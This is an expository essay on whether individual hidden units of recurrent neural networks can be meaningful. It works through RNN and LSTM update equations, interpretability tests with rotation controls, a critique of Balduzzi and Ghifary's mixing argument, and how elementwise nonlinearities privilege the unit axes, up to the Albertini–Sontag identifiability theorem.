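# Whether single dimensions of a recurrent network's hidden state mean anything

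## Recurrent networks, hidden units, and what it is for a unit to mean something

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one item at a time, such as the characters of a text, and carries a vector of numbers, called the *hidden state*, from each time step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only memory, so the first ninety-nine characters can affect how the network handles the hundredth only through this vector. Recurrent networks have generated text and handwriting and translated sentences. According to *xLSTM* (2024), by Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, they led text generation until 2017, when transformers began to replace them. Transformers look back over the whole text instead of carrying a state.

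A *unit*, also called a dimension or a neuron, is one entry of the hidden state. Researchers disagree about whether a single unit can mean anything. Some have found units in language networks that seem to track one describable thing, such as whether a quotation is open. Others argue that no unit can keep a meaning of its own, because the network recomputes every unit from all the others at every step. Both positions depend on how the network computes the units' values and on what it means to say that a unit "means" something.

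### The simple network, worked by hand

Balduzzi and Ghifary (2016), in *Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the basic update as

```
h_t = σ(V h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)
```

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_{t-1} is the old hidden state and h_t is the new one. V and W are matrices of weights, and b is a vector of constants. Training sets all three, and every step uses the same values. The function σ acts *elementwise*, meaning on each unit separately. Common choices are the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1; tanh, which does the same for the range from −1 to 1; and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

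Two units and a single input number are enough to see what happens. Take ReLU for σ, and

```
V = | 0.5  -3  |     W = | 1 |     b = | 1 |
    | 1    0.5 |         | 1 |         | 0 |
```

The hidden state starts at (0, 0) and the first input is 1. The old state contributes nothing, the input contributes (1, 1), and the constants add (1, 0). The sum is (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

The second input is 0, so the new state depends only on the old state, (2, 1), and the constants. Unit 1 receives half its own old value, minus three times unit 2's old value, plus the constant 1, which gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. ReLU turns this into 0. Unit 2 receives unit 1's old value plus half its own, which gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The new hidden state is (0, 2.5).

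Most of unit 2's new value came from unit 1, and unit 1 is at zero only because of unit 2's contribution. This dependence of one unit's new value on other units' old values is called *mixing*. Here it comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries of V, −3 and 1. If those entries were zero, the second step would have given (2, 0.5), and each unit would have depended on its own old value but not the other's. Such an update has *diagonal recurrence*. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) makes the same distinction. It starts from a diagonal matrix and introduces "state mixing" by letting units within small blocks feed into one another.

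### The LSTM, and where its mixing comes in

Much of the evidence about single units comes from a more elaborate network, the long short-term memory or LSTM. It carries two vectors forward, a memory cell c and an output vector h. In the standard form, which *Simplified Minimal Gated Unit Variations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) sets out, the update looks like this once the letters match those above:

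```
f_t = σ(V_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(V_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)        input gate
o_t = σ(V_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)        output gate
z_t = tanh(V_z h_{t-1} + W_z x_t + b_z)     candidate
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ z_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

In these equations, σ is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The equation for c_t contains no matrix, so each entry of the memory cell is a fraction of its own old value plus a fraction of its own candidate. Balduzzi and Ghifary therefore describe the cell as "only updated coordinatewise". For example, an entry at 0.8 stays at about 0.8 while its forget gate is close to 1 and its input gate is close to 0, whatever happens to the other entries.

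However, each of the four matrices V_f, V_i, V_o and V_z is full, so every gate and every candidate depends on every entry of the old h. If the other units drive the forget gate down to 0.1 and the input gate up to 1, and the candidate is −0.5, then the entry changes from 0.8 to 0.1 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.42. Other units therefore influence both when an entry keeps its value and what replaces it. Pöppel and colleagues call these connections "memory mixing". The LSTM can nearly switch off this mixing for one entry at a time, but the simple network can't because it has no gates.

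Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU) in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). A GRU keeps its state in a single vector. Each unit's new value is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate value, and both the weight and the candidate depend on all the units.

An LSTM passes two vectors from step to step, the memory cell c and the vector h, so both count as hidden state. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a visual tool for following single units over time. They use "hidden state" for either vector and found the memory cell easier to work with.

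### Units, directions and axes

A hidden state with two units can be plotted as a point on a map, where unit 1 is the distance east of the origin and unit 2 is the distance north. The state (2, 1) is two steps east and one step north.

A *direction* is a weighted combination of units. "North-east" gives both units a weight of 0.71, so the point's value along it is 0.71 × 2 + 0.71 × 1, or about 2.1. A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

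If we lay a second grid over the same map, turned by 45 degrees, the point stays where it is but its coordinates become 2.12 and −0.71. Describing the same state with different axes is called a *change of basis*, and we compute the new coordinates by multiplying the old ones by an invertible matrix. Because we turned the grid without stretching it, the point's distances from the origin and from every other point are the same on both grids.

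The same matrix can also be used inside the network's update, where it moves the point itself, so that how far east the point lands depends on how far north it was. This is called mixing, and it is a *rotation* when the matrix turns the state without changing its length. Unlike redrawing the grid, which leaves the network unchanged, a rotation in the update changes each unit's value at the next step.

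Strobelt and colleagues point out that the order of the hidden units plays no part in the model's computation, so renumbering them loses nothing. It is much harder to tell whether rotating the axes of the hidden state loses anything.

### Four tests of meaning

People who study representation do not agree on what the word requires. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the word is used in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. On the loosest reading it describes, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter readings require the information to be in a form that later stages could use, or require that those stages actually use it. The philosopher Harding's 2023 criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require both information and use.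 For a single unit, there are four tests: whether it carries the information, whether later stages use that information, whether the finding holds up elsewhere, and whether the unit has anything that an arbitrary direction lacks.

A unit passes the *selectivity test* for X if its value follows X closely over a body of inputs. Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, give a recipe for recurrent networks. Their example is an LSTM with 500 units that completes database queries character by character. The researcher writes a small function for the hypothesis, one that returns 1 on each letter of the keyword SELECT and 0 on every other character, runs it over the same queries as the network, and computes a score, such as the correlation, between the function and each unit. For image networks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via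 Ablation*, use a ratio:

```
selectivity = (mean on X − mean on everything else) / (mean on X + mean on everything else)
```

A unit that averages 0.9 on X and 0.1 elsewhere scores 0.8. As a shortcut, many researchers have looked only at the few inputs on which a unit's value is highest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) judges that measure unreliable, and it does leave out everything the unit does at moderate values. A unit may also respond to several unrelated properties at once, which is called *mixed selectivity*.

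A unit passes the *stability test* if X still describes it at other time steps and in other contexts. Time matters especially in a recurrent network, where a unit might mark an open quotation for twenty characters and then drift. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that a description based on one collection of text can fail on another. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 of BERT, a transformer language model, activated most strongly on sentences about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia it activated most strongly on dated historical events, and in novels on people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

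A unit can also encode information that the network doesn't use. In the *intervention test*, the researcher changes that unit alone and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as it would if X had changed. The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which fixes the unit at a constant value. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared three ways of ranking neurons by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and gender. Two of the rankings came from a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a property from the hidden representation. The third, which used no probe, was better at picking out neurons that the model used, though it did not excel at picking out neurons that gave a probe information. Encoded and used information overlapped but were not the same. Antverg and Belinkov also insist that the intervention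 should change the model's predictions about the attribute being studied and no other.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms, where a bed detector ought to matter. A null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because other components can partly make up for the missing one, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that even when ablation changes behaviour, it cannot establish that the network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because the network was trained with the unit present.

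Some accounts require only selectivity and an effect under intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, says that a neuron corresponds to "blue" if its activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if changing it can shift the output towards or away from blue things. This leaves open whether the individual unit is what matters, since a direction across hundreds of units might meet the same criteria.

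The measurement therefore needs a *rotation control*, which repeats it on randomly rotated axes to see whether the real axes do better. If they do, that is evidence that the unit axes are *privileged*, meaning that the network's equations or its training treat them differently from other directions. The question goes back at least to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that random directions in a network trained on handwritten digits looked as interpretable as its units. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in an image network. They counted how many distinct labelled concepts, such as objects and textures, matched some unit in a layer of 256, and the count fell by 80% after a random rotation. The rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could undo it and compute exactly what it had before.

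The two results probably differ because they come from different measures. The 2013 work relied on judging by eye whether the top inputs shared a pattern. Most directions pass that test, which leaves little room for units to show an advantage. When Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in BERT, the annotators agreed on one for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions.

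De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the random-rotation control on twelve language models, nine of them transformers. In one version, they matched each unit of one model to its most correlated unit in another and measured that correlation on fresh sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 on the real axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all twelve pairs they compared. The real axes still fell short of the best rotation an optimiser could find. They also point out that mixed selectivity does not rule out meaningful units, because a unit that responds to several things may still favour one of them more than a random combination of units would.

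### One invented unit

Suppose a network with two tanh units predicts the next character of a text. Unit 1 tracks chatty wording, and unit 2 tracks whether a quotation is open, in any kind of text. Suppose also that in novels the dialogue is always chatty and the narration never is, so that chatty wording and open quotations coincide exactly. In novels, both units then average 0.3 inside quotations and −0.3 outside, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3, and half the text is inside quotations.

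A researcher with only novels available examines unit 1. Its correlation with open quotations is 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.71, so it passes the selectivity test, and the researcher labels it a "quotation unit".

In news reports, officials speak as formally inside quotation marks as the reporter writes outside them. Unit 1 then has the same average in both places and the correlation drops to zero, so it fails the stability test. It also fails the intervention test. Suppose the network's prediction of a closing quotation mark depends only on unit 2, and the entry of V leading from unit 1 to unit 2 is zero. The researcher can then hold unit 1 at any value without changing how the network closes its quotations, though the network may produce more or fewer contractions.

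In the rotation control for the novels, both units carry the same signal, so adding them doubles the signal while the independent noise grows only by a factor of 1.41. The north-east direction, which corresponds to this sum, therefore correlates with open quotations at 0.82. Every rotation of the two axes yields at least one axis that scores 0.71 or better, so the unit axes are the worst pair available.

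Unit 2 follows quotations in both the novels and the news reports, but it fails the rotation control on the novels for the same reason. It passes on the news reports, where unit 1 contributes nothing, unit 2 scores 0.71, and the better axis of a rotated pair scores between 0.58 and 0.71. A researcher who ran the control only on the novels would have drawn the wrong conclusion about unit 2.

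## The argument that recurrent mixing makes units meaningless

In the invented network, a zero in V kept chatty wording from affecting the quotation unit. Training rarely leaves an entry of V at exactly zero, so in a real network nearly all the units mix. Balduzzi and Ghifary argue that this mixing gives simple recurrent networks "incoherent features", and that LSTMs and GRUs have the same problem. They state their argument in equations, so we can check each step.

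### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the rule in physics that you can add metres to metres but not seconds to volts. To apply this rule to neural networks, Balduzzi and Ghifary define a *type* as a vector space with a way of measuring lengths and angles and one chosen set of perpendicular axes. They allow two vectors to be added only if they have the same type. They also allow elementwise functions such as tanh, and scaling one vector's coordinates by another's, as the gates of an LSTM do. An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, takes the vector from one type to another.

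They then take the simple recurrent update and drop σ, because they think the trouble is already visible without it. If we also leave out the constants and start from a state of zero, the first three states are

```
h_1 = W x_1
h_2 = V W x_1 + W x_2
h_3 = V² W x_1 + V W x_2 + W x_3
```

and in general h_t = Σ V^{t-s} W x_s, summed over all the inputs so far. An input that arrived k steps ago contributes to the state through V^k.

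Any square matrix factors as V = PDQ^T, where P and Q are orthogonal and D is diagonal. When V multiplies a vector, Q^T turns the vector, D stretches it along the axes, and P turns it again. Squaring V gives PDQ^T PDQ^T. Balduzzi and Ghifary count every turn as a move to a new type, so V and V² produce results of different types. The sum for h_3 then adds vectors of different types, which they compare to adding joules to volts.

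Balduzzi and Ghifary also make the complaint without factoring anything. Each row of W picks out one feature of the input, and the current input adds only its amount of feature 1 to unit 1. The previous input adds its features weighted by the first row of V, the input before that adds its features weighted by the first row of V², and so on. In the earlier two-unit network, those weights are (1, 0) for the current input, (0.5, −3) for the previous one and (−2.75, −3) for the one before that. Unit 1 therefore contains a different combination of features from each input, and they call the result "tangled and uninterpretable".

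As evidence, Balduzzi and Ghifary cite two training methods that work badly on recurrent connections. Zaremba and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, works better when it is not applied to the step-to-step connections. Laurent and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales values to a standard mean and spread, fails completely when it is applied to those connections. Neither finding is about what units mean, since a disturbance that enters a network's memory at every step could do harm whether or not the units are interpretable. In their own experiments, Balduzzi and Ghifary measure prediction error, gradients and running time, but do not examine individual units.

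They compare mixing to GOTO, the programming instruction that jumps to any other line. A program full of GOTOs can be correct and still be very hard to follow. They don't claim that mixing makes networks perform badly.

### Joules, volts and a cart

The assignment of types needs the most scrutiny. For an ordinary layer without recurrence, Balduzzi and Ghifary treat P's result as having the type of the output layer. P does the same job in a recurrent layer, again producing a list with one number per unit, but they assign that list a new type each time. The arithmetic doesn't require this. V W x_1 and V² W x_1 are both lists of unit values, and when the network adds such lists, it adds unit 1's number to unit 1's number.

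We can read the types more charitably as a record of how far the axes have turned. Any V is equivalent to a stretch along fixed perpendicular axes followed by the turn PQ^T. Applying V repeatedly repeats the turn, so the state adds up contributions that have turned by different amounts. This is a fair description of most recurrent networks, but neither it nor the comparison with physics settles whether the units are meaningless.

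Physics mixes quantities of different kinds all the time, using conversion factors. Suppose unit 1 is the position of a cart in metres, unit 2 is its velocity in metres per second, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The update is

```
V = | 1  0.1 |
    | 0  1   |
```

The new position is the old position plus 0.1 seconds times the velocity. Multiplying by 0.1 seconds converts metres per second into metres, so the two terms can be added. If a push adds 3 to the velocity, a second push adds 2, and the next step has no push, the states are (0, 3), (0.3, 5) and (0.8, 5). This V mixes the units, and its powers all differ, but unit 1 is still the position at every step and unit 2 is still the velocity. An off-diagonal weight can act as a conversion factor, so mixing need not break the rule against adding unlike quantities.

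Balduzzi and Ghifary admit that the analogy is loose. Squaring a length gives an area, for instance, but in their system applying a function to each coordinate of a vector doesn't change the vector's type.

### A rotation

The argument does better on an update that turns the state by 30 degrees at every step:

```
V = | 0.87  -0.5  |
    | 0.5    0.87 |
```

Inputs enter on unit 1. A number a arrives, and the state is (a, 0). At the next step, V turns this into (0.87a, 0.5a), and a second number, b, is added to unit 1. Unit 1 now holds b + 0.87a, and unit 2 holds 0.5a.

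No unit holds b alone, because unit 1, which held the newest input a moment ago, now holds a blend of a and b. But the state still determines both inputs. Doubling unit 2 gives a, and subtracting 1.73 times unit 2 from unit 1 gives b. If a is 2 and b is 1, the state is (2.73, 1), so a is 2 × 1 = 2 and b is 2.73 − 1.73 = 1. The same two rules work for every pair of inputs, so a later layer with fixed weights could use both numbers.

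The rules for recovering the inputs depend on how old the inputs are. After one more step with no new input, the state is (0.5a + 0.87b, 0.87a + 0.5b), and doubling unit 2 gives 1.73a + b, which is neither a nor b. To recover a, we now multiply unit 2 by 1.73 and subtract unit 1. If a single input arrives and nothing follows it, it is entirely on unit 2 after three steps, on unit 1 with its sign reversed after six, and back where it began after twelve.

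Neither unit passes the stability test, so Balduzzi and Ghifary's conclusion about units is correct for this network. No other direction in the plane would pass either, because V turns them all. The hidden state still contains all the inputs, but the direction that represents each one keeps changing.

### A shift register

Now take three units, with inputs again entering on unit 1:

```
V = | 0  0  0 |
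    | 1  0  0 |
    | 0  1  0 |
```

Unit 2 copies unit 1's old value and unit 3 copies unit 2's. Engineers call this a shift register. If the inputs are 5, 7 and 2, the states are (5, 0, 0), (7, 5, 0) and (2, 7, 5).

No unit keeps any of its own old value, so the mixing could hardly be more thorough. V and V² send the same input to different axes, so by Balduzzi and Ghifary's reasoning the final state adds up incompatible types. Yet each unit has an exact meaning. Unit 1 is the current input, unit 2 is the input one step ago, and unit 3 is the input two steps ago. The number 5 moves from unit to unit, but the stability test concerns the description of each unit, which stays the same.

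Relaxing the rule to permit renumbering would admit the shift register, which renumbers the axes without tilting them, but it would still exclude the cart.

Balduzzi and Ghifary mention, but don't pursue, the remedy of making V symmetric, so that the weight from unit 1 to unit 2 equals the weight from unit 2 to unit 1. The shift register's matrix isn't symmetric, and no symmetric linear network can do the same computation. In a symmetric linear network, an input's component along each eigenvector of V is multiplied by a constant factor at every step. No combination of these components can hold the previous input in full and then drop it completely one step later.

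### A symmetric matrix

A symmetric V factors as PDP^T. The turn at the end of one step cancels the turn at the start of the next, and all the sums take place on one set of axes. Here is a matrix that satisfies the condition:

```
V = | 0.5  0.4 |
    | 0.4  0.5 |
```

Suppose unit 1 receives reports of rain and unit 2 receives reports of wind. One report of rain gives the state (1, 0), which becomes (0.5, 0.4) after one step and (0.41, 0.40) after two. One report of wind gives (0, 1), which becomes (0.4, 0.5) and then (0.40, 0.41). After two steps, both units are close to 0.4 whichever report came in.

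The sum of the two units persists, keeping 90% of its value at each step, while the difference between them keeps only 10%. A researcher could reasonably describe the sum as "bad weather lately", but any such description of one unit would apply equally to the other. This is consistent with Balduzzi and Ghifary's reading of the symmetric case, in which the network amplifies or dampens inputs along the axes that P provides. Those axes are generally directions across several units, so Balduzzi and Ghifary's condition guarantees stable directions, but it guarantees stable units only if V is also diagonal.

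### What the argument establishes

The unfolded sum gives an exact condition for unit i to respond to a single feature of the input, the same one at every age, even if older inputs count for less. The unit's weights for inputs k steps old are row i of V^k. If the inputs can vary every feature independently, these rows are proportional to one another for all k only if row i of V is zero off the diagonal. The unit is then a fading total of feature i.

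This condition applies to a single row, so one unit can satisfy it while the others mix freely. A direction satisfies the corresponding condition if its next value, apart from the new input, is a fixed multiple of its current value. The sum of the units in the weather example satisfies it, but no direction in the rotation example can.

Concluding that units are meaningless also requires assuming that a meaningful unit must track the same input feature whatever the input's age. Position in the cart example violates this assumption, because an old push affects it more than a recent one. So does "the input two steps ago". Both describe the history of inputs, which a recurrent network is meant to track. Balduzzi and Ghifary show that a freely mixing V doesn't *guarantee* that a unit tracks one input feature. Their alternative, the T-RNN, guarantees this through diagonal recurrence.

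A better reason to be pessimistic about units in a linear network is that the network's behaviour doesn't depend on the basis we use to describe it. Michael Jordan shows this for linear models in the chapter on linear algebra in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). For a recurrent network, this means we can pick any invertible matrix M, and every prediction stays the same if we replace V by MVM⁻¹, replace W by MW, and multiply the output weights by M⁻¹.

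The weather example is a case of this. Its V is the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1 after the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. In the diagonal network neither unit affects the other, and in the rotated network the units mix, but the two make identical predictions. They therefore have the same training error, which gives no reason for training to favor the diagonal version. If recurrent networks were linear, finding a meaningful unit would take luck or some bias in the training procedure. Real ones apply σ elementwise, which privileges the unit axes, and Balduzzi and Ghifary removed σ at the outset.

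### Smolensky and Elman on single units

Doubts about single units are much older than the typed argument and did not begin with mixing over time. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejected the simplest account of what a unit's value means, which is that each unit stands for a concept, as a word does, and that connections reflect how closely the concepts are associated. Activation spreading between associated concepts might explain how quickly people name words, but it could not answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Each unit does something very simple, so if the units also had simple meanings, the network would be too weak.

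Smolensky proposed that concepts correspond to complex patterns across many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. This would apply even to a network without recurrence. It is also a weaker claim than that units are meaningless, because Smolensky calls them "subconceptual", which allows a unit to have some meaning as long as it isn't one of the concepts people consciously use. He presented the view as a hypothesis and thought a substantial test was at least a decade away. A unit that reliably tracks open quotations would count against the hypothesis.

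In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. He averaged the hidden states that each of the 29 words produced and grouped the averages by similarity. Verbs separated from nouns, and animate nouns separated from inanimate ones. In a footnote, Elman passed on a warning from Tony Plate that averaging might produce such groups even without learning, because words of the same category follow similar words.

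Even if the groups are real, they are not evidence about whether single units mean anything. The grouping depends only on the distances between hidden states, which don't change when the axes are rotated. The clustering would produce the same tree whether each category had its own unit or was spread over all 150.

A year later, in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) explained why he did not examine units one by one. With 70 hidden units, he could not plot the whole space, and the dimensions that mattered to the task would not necessarily line up with the units. He took "distributed" to mean that the important dimensions "cut across, to some degree" those of the hidden units. He therefore used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the first lies along the greatest variation in the data, the second along the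 greatest remaining variation, and so on.

The second new axis marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had appeared in training. The network has to retain the number of the first noun through "who boys chase", which is the same in both sentences. The two paths stayed apart along this axis until the main verb arrived, then came together when the information was no longer useful.

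Elman's network mixed its units at every step and applied a nonlinearity, yet it kept a grammatical property on a fixed direction for as long as the task required. This is evidence against the claim that mixing makes features uninterpretable. The first axis helped to separate kinds of verb and also main clauses from relative clauses, so it did not isolate a single property. The result doesn't show that the individual units were uninformative. Elman chose the rotated axes because he expected the units to be a poor guide, and he did not report a comparison between the two.

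### What the nonlinearity adds

When Balduzzi and Ghifary put σ back, the unfolded update becomes

```
h_t = σ(V σ(V σ(...) + W x_{t-1} + b) + W x_t + b)
```

They also call this expression uninterpretable, and it has a difficulty that the linear version lacks. Jordan explains in Rumelhart and McClelland that a linear system's response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. In a nonlinear system, the combined response can be larger or smaller than that sum, or even zero.

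With ReLU, how much an input contributes to a unit can depend on the inputs that come after it. In the two-unit network worked by hand earlier, if the second input is 5, raising the first input from 0 to 1 lowers unit 1 by 2.5 one step later. If the second input is 0, the same change lowers unit 1 by only 1.5, because ReLU stops it at zero. If the second input is −2, the change makes no difference, because unit 1 is at zero either way. Without ReLU, the drop would be 2.5 in all three cases.

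This problem is separate from mixing, because it can occur in a network with only one unit. If the unit adds each input to its old value and applies ReLU, an input of −3 lowers a value of 5 to 2 but leaves a value of 0 unchanged.

A unit can still mean something when the contribution of each input depends on the others. The unit I have just described behaves like the length of a queue, with positive inputs for people arriving and negative inputs for people the counter has time to serve. A clerk who could serve three people serves nobody when the queue is empty, so the inputs' contributions have to depend on each other for the unit to track the queue correctly. A unit that tracks quotations would be similar. If the opening and closing marks are identical, the same character has to switch the unit on or off depending on its current value. Even in the T-RNN, later inputs control how much weight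 an earlier one keeps.

Elman (1991) regarded this dependence on context as a strength. His networks have no stored representation of a word by itself, only the state produced by combining the word with the previous state. He compared words to the numbers of a combination lock. A number's effect depends on when you enter it, but the lock still ends up in a definite state, open or shut.

Sometimes, though, people do need to know which input a value came from. Multi-variable time-series models forecast one quantity from several others, such as a city's air pollution from temperature, wind and traffic, and their users want to know which of those mattered. *An interpretable LSTM neural network for autoregressive exogenous model* (2018) says that an LSTM "blindly blends" all the variables in its hidden state, so nobody can separate their contributions by inspecting it. It proposes having each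 unit encode information from only one variable. *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data* (2019) makes the same criticism and gives each variable its own hidden state.

Giving each variable its own part of the hidden state does not fully separate the variables. *Multi-variable LSTM neural network for autoregressive exogenous model* (2018) offers a theorem that each part encodes information "exclusively" from its own variable. Each candidate value does come from one variable, but according to the same proof, the gates depend on all of them. Suppose an entry for temperature is 0.8, its input gate is closed, and its forget gate is 0.9 on calm days and 0.5 on windy ones. The next value is 0.72 on a calm day and 0.40 on a windy one, so anyone who knows the temperature record can tell from that value whether the day was windy.

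A unit can mix several inputs and still mean something. For example, a unit that tracks the risk of smog would have to combine temperature, wind and traffic. Even perfect separation of the inputs would not guarantee meaning, because a unit fed only by temperature could still follow no pattern that anyone can describe.

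## Why an elementwise nonlinearity singles out the unit axes

Balduzzi and Ghifary left out the elementwise nonlinearity σ to avoid complicating their equations further. In the simple update, σ is the only part that distinguishes the unit axes from any others. The weights can be adjusted to suit a new set of axes, but σ can't, because it acts on each unit separately.

### Linear networks have no preferred axes

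As the previous section noted, replacing V with MVM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, doesn't change a linear network's predictions if the other weights change to match. At every step, the new network's state is M times the original network's state, and the new output weights undo the multiplication. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) proves this, and *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) calls the free choice of axes an "inherent redundancy" of the description.

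The cart from the previous section is an example. Unit 1 was its position and unit 2 its velocity, and the states were (0, 3), (0.3, 5) and (0.8, 5). Now take

```
M = | 1  1 |
    | 0  1 |
```

The new unit 1 is the position plus the distance the cart travels in one second at its current velocity, which is where the cart will be in a second if nobody pushes it again. The states become (3, 3), (5.3, 5) and (5.8, 5). For this M, MVM⁻¹ equals V, so only the input and output weights change. A push now adds to both units, and the output subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to recover the position. The two networks' predictions give no reason to prefer a unit for the cart's current position over one for its future position.

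Whether a linear network mixes its units can depend on the axes. The weather network, for example, became diagonal after a rotation. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) gives the exact condition for linear networks whose V changes from step to step with the input. One fixed M makes every V diagonal if and only if each V is diagonalisable and all of them commute, meaning that any two have the same combined effect in either order. The cart and the shift register fail because their matrices have too few independent eigenvectors. The 30-degree rotation meets the condition only if units can hold complex numbers. According to Rochau, many widely used networks meet it, including the Mamba family, but DeltaNet and RWKV-7 generally do not because their matrices don't commute. In networks that meet the condition, any mixing of the units is due to the choice of axes.

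Rochau also considers axes that move. In the rotation example, if the axes turned by 30 degrees at every step, each old input would keep the same coordinates, but the input and output weights would have to change at every step. If V depends on the input, those weights may have to depend on everything the network has read so far.

### What tanh does to a rotated state

Applying tanh to the state (1, 0) gives (0.76, 0). If we first rotate the state by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), tanh turns that into (0.61, 0.61), and rotating back gives (0.86, 0). The state shrinks less when it lies between the unit axes than when it lies along one of them.

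Tanh squeezes the whole plane into a square with corners at (±1, ±1). A state of length 3 along a unit axis shrinks to length 0.995, just inside one side of the square, while a state of the same length along the diagonal shrinks to 1.37, close to a corner. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a state of length 0.1 shrinks to 0.0997 on the axis and 0.0998 on the diagonal. A tanh network whose units stay close to zero is therefore nearly linear, and its axes are nearly arbitrary.

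One step after a single report of rain, the linear weather network predicts 0.9, the sum of its two units, and the equivalent diagonal network gives the same value. With tanh added to both, the predictions differ, at 0.66 for the original and 0.71 for the diagonal network.

A researcher can still plot the states of a tanh network on rotated axes, as Elman did, without losing any information. But the update in the new coordinates has to undo the rotation, apply tanh and rotate again, so each coordinate is no longer just the tanh of its own summed input.

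A nonlinear function does not have to single out any axes. For example, a function that shrinks the whole vector by a factor depending only on its length treats all directions alike. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the functions that commute with every rotation and reflection form a class slightly wider than the identity. If a network uses one of these functions and its recurrence matrix V is symmetric, it still has an equivalent with diagonal recurrence.

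Multiplication by a constant is the only elementwise function that commutes with every rotation. Rotation leaves the zero state where it is, so σ(0) must be 0. Rotating (r, 0) by an angle θ puts r cos θ on the first axis, so σ(r cos θ) must equal cos θ times σ(r). For this to hold for every r and θ, the graph of σ must be a straight line through the origin.

### The changes that tanh permits

Rewriting a network with M while keeping σ works if M commutes with σ, meaning that applying M and then σ gives the same result as applying σ and then M. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) proves by induction over time steps that this rewriting leaves a recurrent network's outputs unchanged for any such M.

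Very few invertible matrices M commute with elementwise tanh. Applying M and tanh in either order to a vector whose only nonzero entry is x, in position j, must give the same result, so tanh(mx) must equal m tanh(x) for each entry m in column j. With m = 2 and x = 1, the left side is 0.96 and the right side is 1.52. The two sides are equal for every x only if m is 0, 1 or −1. If a row contained two 1s, tanh(x + y) would also have to equal tanh(x) + tanh(y), but at x = y = 1 the two sides are again 0.96 and 1.52. A row with −1 in place of either or both 1s fails in the same way. Since M is invertible, each row and each column therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1.

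Such a matrix reorders the units and flips the signs of some of them. With n units there are n! orders and 2^n patterns of signs, making 2^n·n! matrices. For two units, these are the eight rotations and reflections that map the tanh square onto itself. For 70 units, the number in Elman's 1991 network, there would be about 10^121 matrices.

None of these versions blends one unit with another. If a unit's correlation with open quotations is 0.71, every other version has a unit whose correlation is 0.71 or −0.71. The sign flips matter when researchers look only at the inputs on which a unit's value is highest, because in an equally good version of the same tanh network, the corresponding unit's value is lowest on those inputs.

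### The theorem of Albertini and Sontag

The argument so far shows that reordering units and flipping their signs leave the network's behaviour unchanged, but it does not rule out a completely different set of weights that produces the same behaviour. Albertini and Sontag's *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* rules this out for a large class of networks.

In the letters used here, their network is

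```
h_t = D h_{t-1} + σ(V h_{t-1} + W x_t)
y_t = C h_t
```

C holds the output weights, and D is a diagonal matrix that lets a unit carry over part of its old value directly. Setting D to zero gives the simple network without the constants b. The state starts at zero. The theorem has these conditions:

- σ is odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), and has derivatives of every order.
- The slope of σ at zero is not zero, infinitely many of its derivatives at zero are nonzero, and its slope approaches zero far from the origin.
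- No row of W is zero, and no two rows are equal or opposite.
- Every unit has a nonzero weight to at least one output.
- V + D and W are *controllable*: the columns of W, (V + D)W, (V + D)²W and so on together span all n dimensions.

If two networks that meet these conditions give the same outputs for every input sequence, they have the same number of units, and reordering the units and flipping some signs turns the weights of one into the weights of the other.

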